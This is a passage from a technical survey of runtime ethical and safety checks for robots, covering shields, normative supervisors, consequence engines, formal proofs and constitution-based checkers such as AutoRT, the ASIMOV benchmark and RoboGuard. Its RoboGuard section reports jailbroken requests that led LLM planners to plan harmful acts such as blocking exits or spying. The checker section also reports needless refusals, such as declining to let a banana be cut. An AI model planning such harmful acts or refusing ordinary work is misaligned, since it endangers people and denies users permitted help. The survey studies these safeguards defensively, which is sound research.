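SLEEC@run.time responds to conditions that already hold, which is sometimes too late. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, while nothing is yet wrong. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* to explain why a learned policy needs a check that plans ahead. Their check, called a shield, intervenes only when an action could make a violation unavoidable.

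Before the robot starts, engineers compute a shield from a rule that something must never happen and a simplified model of the surroundings, which gives every state that could follow each action. The computation treats the problem as a game in which the robot chooses an action and the surroundings determine which of those states follows. Let W be the set of states from which the robot can avoid ever breaking the rule, whatever the surroundings do.

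The standard way to find W is by elimination. Write Post(s, a) for the set of states that could follow action a in state s, and let W₀ contain every state that does not itself break the rule. Then repeat

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ }

until no more states drop out. The states that remain form W. In a state s, the shield allows an action a only if Post(s, a) ⊆ W, meaning that every possible successor lies in W.

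Suppose the care-home robot moves on a grid with two rows, A and B, and four columns. Cell B4 is the top of a staircase, and the rule is never to enter it. The robot can stay where it is or move one cell left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Cells B2 and B3 are wet. Whatever the robot tries to do on a wet cell, it may slide one cell to the right instead.

W₀ contains every cell except B4. Round 1 removes B3, because any action there may end in B4. B2 stays, because a slide from B2 ends in B3, which is still in W₀. Round 2 removes B2, because B3 is now gone. Round 3 removes nothing, so the elimination stops.

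| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | in W | in W | in W | in W |
| Row B | in W | wet, drops out in round 2 | wet, drops out in round 1 | staircase |

The shield therefore blocks "down" in A2, A3 and A4, blocks "right" in B1, and allows everything else. It keeps the robot out of B2 even though B2 is two cells from the stairs and a single slide there does no harm.

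Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger case, a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Their game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in before it can close. This threshold follows from the tank's limit, the valve's timing and the model of the flow, and is not itself written into the rules.

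A shield can give the robot's policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second arrangement suits a robot that already has a policy, because the policy needs no information about the shield. The learning software can also penalise each replaced choice, but this does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid such choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

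Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than the model of the surroundings makes necessary. They also prove that the guarantee holds whatever the policy has learned, provided that the model includes everything that can really happen. If a cleaner mops B1 and nobody updates the model, the shield will keep treating B1 as dry, and the robot may slide from there towards the stairs. The guarantee also covers only what the model represents. To shield the robot against entering an occupied bedroom without knocking, engineers would need states that record whether the room is occupied and whether the robot has knocked.

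The construction has changed little since. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still builds its shields for games of this kind from W, and adds its own definition of when a shield interferes as little as possible. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes shields easier to produce, with tools that generate the model automatically from a simulated grid world and compute the risk of each action in each state. Engineers then choose how much risk to accept, so they don't have to rule out every action that could go wrong.

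In one of its tests, an agent learned to cross a grid without slipping into lava, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. On average over five runs, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept committing violations throughout training. A second test added an adversary that could catch the agent. It used a threshold of zero, and its shield assumed the adversary would make the move worst for the agent.

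A threshold would change the result for the care-home grid. Suppose the robot slides once in every hundred actions on a wet cell. From B3, even its safest action has a 0.01 risk of reaching the stairs. From B2, it would have to slide twice in a row, a risk of 0.0001. A threshold of 0.001 would therefore open B2 and keep B3 closed. The robot would gain a useful route, but people would have to decide whether to accept an average of one fall down the stairs per ten thousand trips through B2.

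### When every option breaks a rule

If a visitor pushes the robot into B2, every action may take it further from safety, and the strict shield then allows none. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues propose a supervisor that still returns actions in such a state. It receives the agent's current state and a list of possible actions and removes those that break a rule. The learned policy then selects the action it ranks highest from the rest. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor passes on the least bad ones.

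They tested it on a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for extra points for a while after eating a special pellet. The added rule for "vegan" Pac-Man forbids eating ghosts. The game has no "eat" action, only moves in four directions and "stop", so the supervisor uses linking rules, under which moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within reach to the north. These rules serve the same purpose as the description step in the five-step proposal.

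The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule normally holds but another rule can override it. For example, one rule might forbid a robot to enter an occupied bedroom until someone answers. A second rule could permit entry when a person has fallen, which would cancel the prohibition without requiring the robot to go in. To require entry, the maintainers write an obligation to enter and declare it stronger than the prohibition. The logic yields an obligation only if some applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. The proof records which rules determined the result, so people can see why the supervisor ruled out an action.

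To find the least bad action, the supervisor supposes in turn that each possible action is obligatory and runs the logic again. It counts the rules that still apply and subtracts the rules that the supposition defeats:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The system chooses the action with the highest score and uses the learned policy to break ties. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century author of that school, discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas, and the principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

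Counting rules treats them all as equally serious. Suppose the care-home robot hears a cry at night from behind a closed door and can enter, wait outside or drive on. Two rules forbid entering, one to protect privacy and the other to protect sleep. A third forbids waiting outside when someone may be in danger, and a fourth forbids driving on. Entering breaks two rules and follows two, for a score of 0. Waiting and driving on each break one and follow three, for a score of 2. The robot therefore stays out, and its learned habits determine whether it waits or drives on.

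A maintainer who foresaw the case could add a permission to enter when someone may be in danger, which would cancel both prohibitions. Ranking the principles by seriousness, as Dennis and Fisher propose, would also let the robot enter if protection from danger ranked highest. Counting rules doesn't require agreement on which principles matter most, but a database with many minor rules about privacy and few about danger would bias the robot towards privacy in every emergency.

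In the 2021 tests, a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 0.89 blue and 0.81 orange ghosts per game. With the supervisor running, it ate none in 100 games. The 2022 tests used a policy with more training and ran 1,000 games. The supervisor reduced the averages from 0.87 ghosts of each colour to 0.023 blue and 0.02 orange, or about one ghost every 23 games. The agent won 90.7 per cent of games with the supervisor and 90.9 per cent without it. The supervisor therefore prevented nearly all the violations, but the perfect score in the first test was probably due partly to the small number of games.

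Some violations happened because ghosts had trapped Pac-Man and left him no permitted move. In the 2021 tests, others happened when Pac-Man reached a special pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked, so the rule did not apply. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise the act as unethical.

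The supervisor records each violation and the state of the game when it happened. From these reports, Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a rule to keep him away from them. They tested the rule in a "vegetarian" version of the game that protects only the blue ghost. Over 100 games, violations fell from about one (an average of 0.01 per game) to none, while the share of games won fell from 94 to 87 per cent. A shield could find such places before the first violation if it had a model of how ghosts move. The supervisor needs no such model, but people have to identify these places from the violations it reports.

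Neufeld and colleagues say that the supervisor can also handle duties that arise from breaking other duties, which the temporal logic used for shields cannot properly express. They designed the supervisor so that its rules can change while the agent runs, whereas engineers compute a shield in advance for a fixed rule.

Later work by the same group moved the rules into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor's verdicts to decide when to punish the agent as it learns, and balances this against the agent's ordinary goal. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a way of counting violations, to widen the range of rules agents can learn from. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) trains agents to minimise penalties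 for violations, and reports success with exceptions, time limits and duties that follow a violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) continues this work with what its subtitle calls a "normative end-to-end pipeline".

Training of this kind can teach an agent to avoid a trap several moves ahead. The 2021 supervisor could do this only after people had written a rule about the trap. But later learning can weaken any safeguard added during training, so a supervisor would still have to check the robot after delivery.

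## Simulating a behaviour before carrying it out

Software can check a rule about an action, such as "Knock before entering a bedroom", by comparing it with a description of what the robot is about to do. To apply a rule about an outcome, such as "Do not let a person come to harm", the robot has to predict what will follow from each of its options, including standing still. Driving two metres down a corridor is harmless if the corridor is empty, but dangerous if a resident is about to step out of a doorway. Standing still can also break the rule, for example if a resident is walking towards a wet floor and the robot could have blocked the way.

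A shield also relies on predictions, but engineers compute them in advance. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a "consequence engine" that makes predictions while the robot operates, starting from its current situation. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield favours this approach for a practical reason, which is that simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot on duties or virtues. SLEEC@run.time suggests that duties are manageable once people have written them down. Simulation is still attractive for a robot that learns, because it might reveal harm from a behaviour that no rule-writer anticipated.

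### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe an engine that works in four steps.

1. A tracker supplies the current positions and movements of the robot and the people near it.
2. The engine goes through a list of actions the robot could take next and simulates each one, using a model of the robot, the people and the surroundings.
3. An evaluator gives each simulated outcome a danger score for the robot and for each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
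4. A short logical rule ranks the actions, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses with the help of that ranking.

The engine runs alongside the controller, so the robot can still work without it. In one example, a robot and a person are both moving towards a hole in the ground, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
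|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here, the least dangerous action is to collide with her, which stops her before she reaches the hole. A rule against touching people would have blocked the only action that helps her.

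### The hole-in-the-floor trials

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck ran the engine, and another stood in for the human. The second robot drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles, but could not detect the hole. The hole was virtual, a 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, and a tracking system sent the position of everything to the robot running the engine.

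The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The engine began a new cycle every half second, which was enough time to simulate about 300 seconds of movement. In each cycle, the team tested about 30 actions, simulating each one 10 seconds ahead. Each action was a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal.

In the first trial the ethical robot was alone, and it avoided the hole in every run. In the second, it left its route to intercept the stand-in, whose obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not report how many runs they did.

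The third trial added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), which is Winfield's own account, gives the results of 33 runs:

- in 16 runs the robot saved one stand-in,
- in 3 runs it saved both,
- in 14 runs it saved neither.

According to Winfield, the robot clearly had time to save one stand-in, but it sometimes dithered, setting off towards one, switching to the other and reaching neither in time. Its successes depended on chance, because small differences in starting time and position made one stand-in appear to be in danger slightly earlier.

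The robot dithers because its engine keeps no memory between cycles. This lets each new cycle correct the errors of the last one, but it also discards the decision to save a particular person. The team could have added a tie-breaking rule but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should be chosen on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is reasonable in a laboratory. In a care home, almost any tie-breaking rule would be better than dithering, so a rule database for robots of this kind should contain one.

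### Four experiments with humanoids

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to small humanoid NAO robots in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. Their "ethical layer" checks behaviour proposed by the robot's controller, simulating and scoring it before the robot carries it out. A second NAO stood in for the human. The arena contained two tables, A and B, and in each experiment one of them counted as dangerous.

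About once a second, the ethical robot used the direction of the stand-in's gaze to infer which table the stand-in was heading for. It then considered up to five destinations: the two tables and three points on the stand-in's predicted path. It dropped any point it could not reach before the stand-in. The simulation moved both robots in straight lines and stopped them if they came within half a metre of each other. It followed each path to its end, with no fixed time limit.

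The layer then converted the stand-in's final distance from the dangerous table, d metres, into a safety level:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The level is about 0.08 at the table and about 0.92 half a metre away. If the level was 0.75 or lower, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 centimetres or less, the stand-in's safety alone determined the action's score. Above 0.75, the score depended on whether the robot was obeying an order and on its own safety, with obedience counting for more. The robot changed course only if the best action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This margin stopped it from switching because of small errors in the scores. It might also reduce dithering, but no experiment included a second person.

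Vanderelst and Winfield meant the scoring to reproduce Asimov's three laws, which they used as a convenient test but did not recommend. Each experiment tested one part of the ranking.

| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal is the dangerous table; nobody gives an order | went to the safe table |
| The stand-in orders it to the dangerous table | went there |
| The stand-in walks towards the dangerous table | intercepted the stand-in, going closer to the danger itself |
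| The same, but the stand-in has ordered it to the other table | intercepted the stand-in first, then obeyed |

Vanderelst and Winfield show the paths from five trials of each experiment and describe the behaviour as consistent with the laws, but give no success rate. The same code produced all four results, which is good evidence that the ranking works as intended. However, a ranking set by a few numbers is easy to reverse, and in a separate experiment they modified an ethical layer to produce harmful behaviour.

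### What the proofs establish

Trials cover only the situations that someone sets up. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and others have gone further by using a model checker to prove results about ethical choice in simplified models. The best-known result is that an agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) proves this for an uncrewed aircraft.

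The aircraft's software treats its normal plans as ethical. When those plans fail, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The software compares the plans on the most serious concerns first and chooses the one with the least serious violations.

In one scenario, the brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft (seriousness 1) and hitting the runway lights (2). Turning right risks damaging the aircraft (1) and hitting a member of staff (3). Going straight on risks hitting an aircraft with people on board (4). The software therefore turns left.

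For another scenario, in which an intruding aircraft approaches head-on, the model checker tried every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It examined 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property. The properties have the form

always: (the agent believes its plan violates concern φ) → (the agent believes every untried plan violates φ or something at least as serious)

Both halves of the formula describe the agent's beliefs. In the usual summary, "knows" means only that the software has stored a label. The labels come from a planner outside the proof, and in the prototype the planners were hard-coded for each scenario. If the planner in the runway scenario failed to detect the member of staff, turning right would be labelled only "damage to own aircraft" and would rank as the most ethical plan. The aircraft would then drive towards the person, and a property of this form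 would still hold.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to a new version of the consequence engine. They gave it four abstract actions and had the model checker try every combination of outcomes for them. They proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other action. This proof also takes the predictions as given.

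They also placed the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, a robot and two humans. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal and that the first human never fell into the hole, but the second human fell in with a probability of about 0.72.

The robot's first move caused this. Nobody was in danger yet, so the robot went to the corner closest to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its straight path to the second human. The engine had chosen correctly by its own rule at each step, but it considered only one action at a time. Unlike a shield, it did not look for positions with no good options, so it could not reject a harmless move that led to one.

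Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also point out that the engine ranks people before robots however severe the outcome, so it could not let a robot pass slightly too close to someone to avoid being destroyed.

### Making the judgement open to inspection

A single score is hard to explain afterwards. If the ethical layer gives one action 0.31 and another 0.25, a nurse cannot tell from the numbers whether the robot was protecting a patient or obeying an order. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) replaces the score with comparisons in a fixed order. The layer first compares how far each action keeps the human from danger. If both keep the human far enough away, it compares how well they carry out the human's order, and then how safe they are for the robot.

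The new layer can also propose actions. If every action suggested by the controller would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. An "ethical black box" records, with time stamps, positions, the actions considered, their measurements, the beliefs in force and the rule that decided between the actions. In the five-step scheme, the planner would help the robot amend a behaviour, and the record would help people investigate a wrong verdict.

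Bremner and colleagues repeated the four humanoid experiments and added a fifth. They present one trial of each, which they describe as representative of several. In one rescue, the simulation's estimate of the robot's walking time was wrong, so the robot approached the stand-in from the side instead of from the planned point on its path. The robot still stopped the stand-in because the layer updated the plan about once a second.

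In the fifth experiment, an extra rule made the robot prefer points where it would have longer to wait. It reached the stand-in's path in time, but met the stand-in much closer to the danger. The team had also reduced the distance that counted as dangerous from 1 metre to 0.5 metres, so the extra rule may not explain the whole difference.

They then proved that the decision component respects the order of the three laws. With two actions to compare, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three actions, the team stopped the first attempt after a week. After they added assumptions about how the comparisons behave, each proof took between 64 and 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. A manufacturer could wait three days for a proof before a product launch, but the maintainers of a rule database would have to repeat such proofs whenever they changed the order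 of the rules.

Bremner and colleagues qualify this result. They write that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

All these systems apply one fixed ranking. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), software by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, can instead judge the same action under several ethical theories. It uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from actions to their effects, together with the value of each effect and a record of which effects the robot intends.

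In the example of the hole, the choice of ethical theory changes what the robot should do. The causal graph would run from "turn right" to "collision" to "the person stops before the hole". A utilitarian test compares the total danger, which is 8 for the collision and 10 for standing still, so the robot should turn right. The principle of double effect, which kept the lights off in the smart-home fire, rules out turning right because the collision is a bad effect and the means of saving the person. A database that served robots under different ethical theories could keep one causal graph and change only the test, but every test would give a wrong answer if an arrow were missing from the graph.

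### Prediction errors and learned behaviour

The trials succeeded with crude predictions partly because everything moved slowly. The e-puck stand-in travelled about 3.5 centimetres between one run of the engine and the next, and the NAO stand-in about 3 centimetres. If either strayed from the predicted straight line, the next run corrected the error before it mattered. A person walking at one metre per second covers 50 centimetres in half a second, and could leave the room in the 10 seconds that the engine looked ahead.

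The stand-ins were also unusually easy to model. Each had a simple program that made it stop or turn when another robot came near, and the ethical robot's predictions relied on that response. A resident with a walking frame, by contrast, might step around the robot, freeze or trip over it. Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part of the layer, but they expect models for limited jobs to be feasible. They cite a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort while lifting them from a bed.

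A newly learned behaviour creates a different problem, because the simulator needs a model of the robot's own controller. This model was easy to write for the e-pucks, which used a fixed set of programmed movements. A learned policy changes with each lesson, so the simulator would have to run the current version. If the policy responds to camera images, the simulator must also generate images realistic enough for the policy to react as it would in the building.

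The most serious errors come from effects that the simulator does not represent. Suppose the care-home robot simulates its habit of entering bedrooms without knocking. The simulated robot opens the door, avoids the furniture and puts the linen down without touching anyone, so the danger score is 0. The model includes only positions and speeds, so it leaves out the resident's embarrassment, and the engine approves the habit.

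Some effects appear too late for the simulation to catch. If the robot learns to save time by leaving its trolley in the corridor, nothing bad happens within the simulated 10 seconds, but a resident may fall over the trolley an hour later. The ethical layer's score could also miss harm that occurs along the way, since it uses only the distance from danger at the end of each path.

In both examples, a score of 0 could mean that the simulator tested for the harm and found none, or that it could not represent the harm. A safer design would report these separately. The maintainers could list the effects each simulator can represent, such as collisions and falls, and the robot could ask a person whenever a relevant rule concerned an effect not on the list. Because the bedroom habit involves a privacy rule, the robot would refer it to a person or to a check based on explicit rules.

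Learned prediction is another possible remedy. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the humanoid paper, distinguishes simulation from association, in which the robot stores or learns which outcomes follow which actions. Vanderelst and Winfield expect association to need less computing, and simulation to cope better with situations new to the robot. They also suggest that simulation avoids the need for an exhaustive hazard analysis, since the robot models the hazards as it goes. That seems too optimistic, because in the e-puck trials the team had to tell the robot where the hole was.

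A learned world model, a more powerful form of association, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's sensors will register after an action. It could learn effects that no programmer entered, such as residents flinching when the door opens without a knock. However, it is least reliable for actions unlike those in its recordings, as newly learned behaviours often are. If the recordings came from a home where residents had stopped objecting to unannounced visits, the model would also predict no reaction to such visits. Someone must still decide which predicted events count as harm.

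## Checking robot plans with language models and written constitutions

A consequence engine needs a simulator, and SLEEC@run.time needs people to write each rule using conditions that the robot's sensors can detect. Language models allow a third kind of check. If the robot's plan is a list of steps in English and the rules are also in English, a model can check whether they conflict. Roboticists asked in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots answered that nobody could program laws written in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this answer and argue that it no longer holds, because engineers can now paste the laws into a model's instructions. A list of rules used this way is called a constitution.

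The check is better suited to robots that plan in words. A language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, produces such a plan. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so it leaves no written plan to check. Some systems combine the two, so a checker can read the planned steps but not the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one example, Google DeepMind's current system, in which a reasoning model plans the task in steps and a vision-language-action model carries them out.

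### From camera image to verdict

The check adapts the five-step scheme to models that read text and images. For the care-home robot, it would have these stages.

1. A vision-language model describes the scene: a corridor, a closed door marked 14, a trolley of linen.
2. The planner states what it intends to do: "Take two sheets to room 14."
3. The software retrieves the rules that might apply, such as "Respect the privacy of residents."
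4. A model receives the scene, the plan and the rules, and answers whether the plan breaks any of them.
5. The robot carries out the plan, changes it, drops it or asks a person.

The third stage is the least developed. The systems described below give the model the entire constitution every time, which works for a few dozen rules but would be slow with a large shared database.

The first two stages determine whether the check can find the robot's bad habit of entering rooms without knocking. The plan "Take two sheets to room 14" breaks no rule, because it doesn't mention knocking. The robot learned the habit as part of its movement, which the plan doesn't describe in that much detail. To catch it, the software would also need the robot's log of door openings.

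### AutoRT and the first robot constitution

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) tested an early version of this pipeline at Google DeepMind. The robots were meant to collect their own training data, so they had to invent tasks as well as carry them out. Over seven months, 53 robots attempted tasks about 77,000 times in four office buildings.

The team wrote the constitution by hand. Its foundational rules adapted Asimov's laws. Safety rules discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, while "embodiment" rules covered the robot's limits, such as having only one arm. A vision-language model described each scene, and a language model, given the constitution, proposed tasks. A second call to a language model, with the same constitution, then assigned each task to a human operator or one of two automatic controllers, or rejected it with a reason.

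In 64 ordinary scenes, the first step proposed 259 tasks, of which people judged 31 unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of the 31 (55 per cent), but also 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The remote operators refused the other 14 unsuitable tasks, almost half of the 31.

Ahn and colleagues also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including knives, lifelike toy animals and people. They then removed the constitution from one or both steps.

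| Where the constitution was used | Safe share of the tasks that remained | Unsafe tasks the filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 5 of 34 (15%) | 12 of 41 |
| Filter only | 8 of 14 (57%) | 35 of 41 |
| Proposing tasks only | 26 of 39 (67%) | 2 of 15 |
| Both steps | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 15 |

Written rules changed what the models proposed and accepted. Even with rules at both steps, one in six of the remaining tasks was unsafe. Ahn and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot guarantee that a model will follow it. They kept conventional safety controls and human supervisors, each of whom watched three to five of the mobile robots.

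### Rules generated from imagined accidents

A short handwritten constitution will leave out most everyday dangers, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Sermanet and colleagues therefore had models write the rules.

The process began with ordinary photographs taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make a scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the new picture and, for each one, wrote desirable and undesirable instructions, along with rules to prevent the bad outcomes. For the chainsaw picture, it wrote a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Context matters because a demolition robot may need to pick up the chainsaw, while a robot butler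 clearing the table should not.

This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. The best results came from a merging procedure that goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and adding it creates no ethical conflict. In a second procedure, a language model amends the rules. It invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no further problem or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the amendment replaces the absolute ban on injury with a duty to minimise harm.

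Sermanet and colleagues had a model turn 338,265 injury reports from US hospital emergency departments in 2023 into questions for a test called the ASIMOV benchmark. One question is whether a school caretaker should leave a freshly mopped corridor without a warning sign. The constitutions' rules were all based on images, so the injury questions tested whether those rules also helped with accidents from another source.

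Some generated rules were unsuitable. One required the robot to avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision", which would prevent the care-home robot from opening doors by itself. Sermanet and colleagues think some healthcare establishments might want such a rule, and they expect people to review and edit a constitution before any robot uses it.

### How often the verdicts matched human ones

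People labelled instructions in the benchmark as desirable or undesirable, and a verdict counted as correct if it agreed with their label. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, testing each with the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Each constitution was scored in two modes. In the normal mode, the model judged the instruction. In the reversed mode, the model was told to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. The reversed mode measures how much of the verdict comes from the written rules and how much from the model's own values.

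| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Reversed mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, after 10 rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", after 1 round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, after 2 rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
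| 128 rules generated from images, after 10 rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3 per cent averages the two modes. In the normal mode, which is closer to how a robot would use a constitution, the same rules raised agreement from 83.6 to 87.7 per cent. The rules may not account for all of that gain, because without a constitution the model had to classify an instruction as desirable or not, which Sermanet and colleagues admit is a more ambiguous question than whether it breaks a given rule.

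The reversed mode shows that long constitutions add specific rules that depend less on the model's judgement. A model can apply "do not leave the fenced area" without any idea of what is good, whereas a short appeal to good conduct relies on the model for nearly everything. However, the longest constitution, at 298,000 characters, is hard to review and takes the model time to process for every verdict. The science-fiction rules score only two points lower on average and are a twenty-fourth of the length. Amending constitutions is also unreliable, since it improved many of the generated ones but made Asimov's laws worse.

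The same rules can give different results with different models. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 87.6 per cent agreement when given Asimov's laws, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 92.0 per cent. Gemini did better with no constitution (89.7 per cent) and best with six generated rules (94.7 per cent). The maintainers of a shared database would have to test each rule on every model their robots use, and again after each model update.

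Sermanet and colleagues also tried a checker on live video. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana. When a hand lay on the chopping board instead, it refused, cited the rule against harming living things and suggested moving the hand. In another session, it refused to let a banana be cut because bananas are fragile, which is plainly a mistake. It also refused to let an egg be cut because an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard that refusal as a moral judgement on which people disagree.

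A later version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has harder questions about physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* to test the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would affect the risk was 74 per cent. The second figure matters more for checking robot plans, because a checker has to judge actions.

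Models also did worse with pictures than with text. In one test, a model received one of the robot's physical limits, such as its maximum load, and had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Smaller models, which can run on the robot itself and respond quickly, were generally weaker. Longer reasoning improved the results, but it also delays the verdict. Extra training on examples of reasoning about safety limits improved the results too.

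### RoboGuard: from a general rule to a constraint for one scene

In the systems described so far, a language model gives the final verdict. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model only to interpret the rules and then uses logic to compare the robot's plan with them. RoboGuard starts with a description of the robot's possible actions and a few general rules. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

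While the robot operates, its mapping software keeps a graph of the places it can reach and the objects and people in them. A language model reads this graph and works through the rules one by one, reasoning in steps. For each rule, it writes a constraint in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. RoboGuard combines the constraints into one formula:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Suppose the care-home robot has separate commands for knocking and entering. The privacy rule could then become

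¬enter(room_14) W knock(door_14)

where W means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. In words, the robot must not enter room 14 before it has knocked.

The software turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each step of a plan. Here, the automaton starts in the state "not yet knocked". Knocking moves it to "may enter", but entering first moves it to "rule broken", and no later step can undo that. RoboGuard runs the proposed plan through the automaton and accepts it if the automaton ends in a permitted state. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the constraints.

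Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed, but they do not prove that φ_safe is the right formula. If the language model omits the privacy rule, or the robot has no command for knocking, the automaton will enforce an incomplete formula.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o and seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit, colliding with a person or spying on someone. They wrote ten versions of each task and ran them in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per test. As a worst case, they included requests deliberately worded to make a language model plan something it would normally refuse. The table shows how often the robot carried out an unsafe plan.

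| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, worst-case requests | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Wheeled robot, plain requests | 0% | 0% |
| Wheeled robot, worst-case requests | 100% | 0% |

The robot still completed all ten safe tasks in both settings, although ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional needless refusals. The perfect result on the real robot comes from 35 harmful requests, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 8 per cent. Ravichandran and colleagues say the real robot did better because they could create harder scenes in simulation.

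The remaining failures came from the interpretation step, where the language model missed some constraints that depended on the order of events and sometimes failed to identify an object such as a hammer as a possible weapon. The knocking rule also depends on the order of events, so it may be harder for RoboGuard than a simple ban on entering. Reasoning in steps cut the failure rate in the office-building simulations from 12.8 to 4.3 per cent. Without that reasoning, and with a setting that makes the model's output more random, the rate rose to 25.7 per cent.

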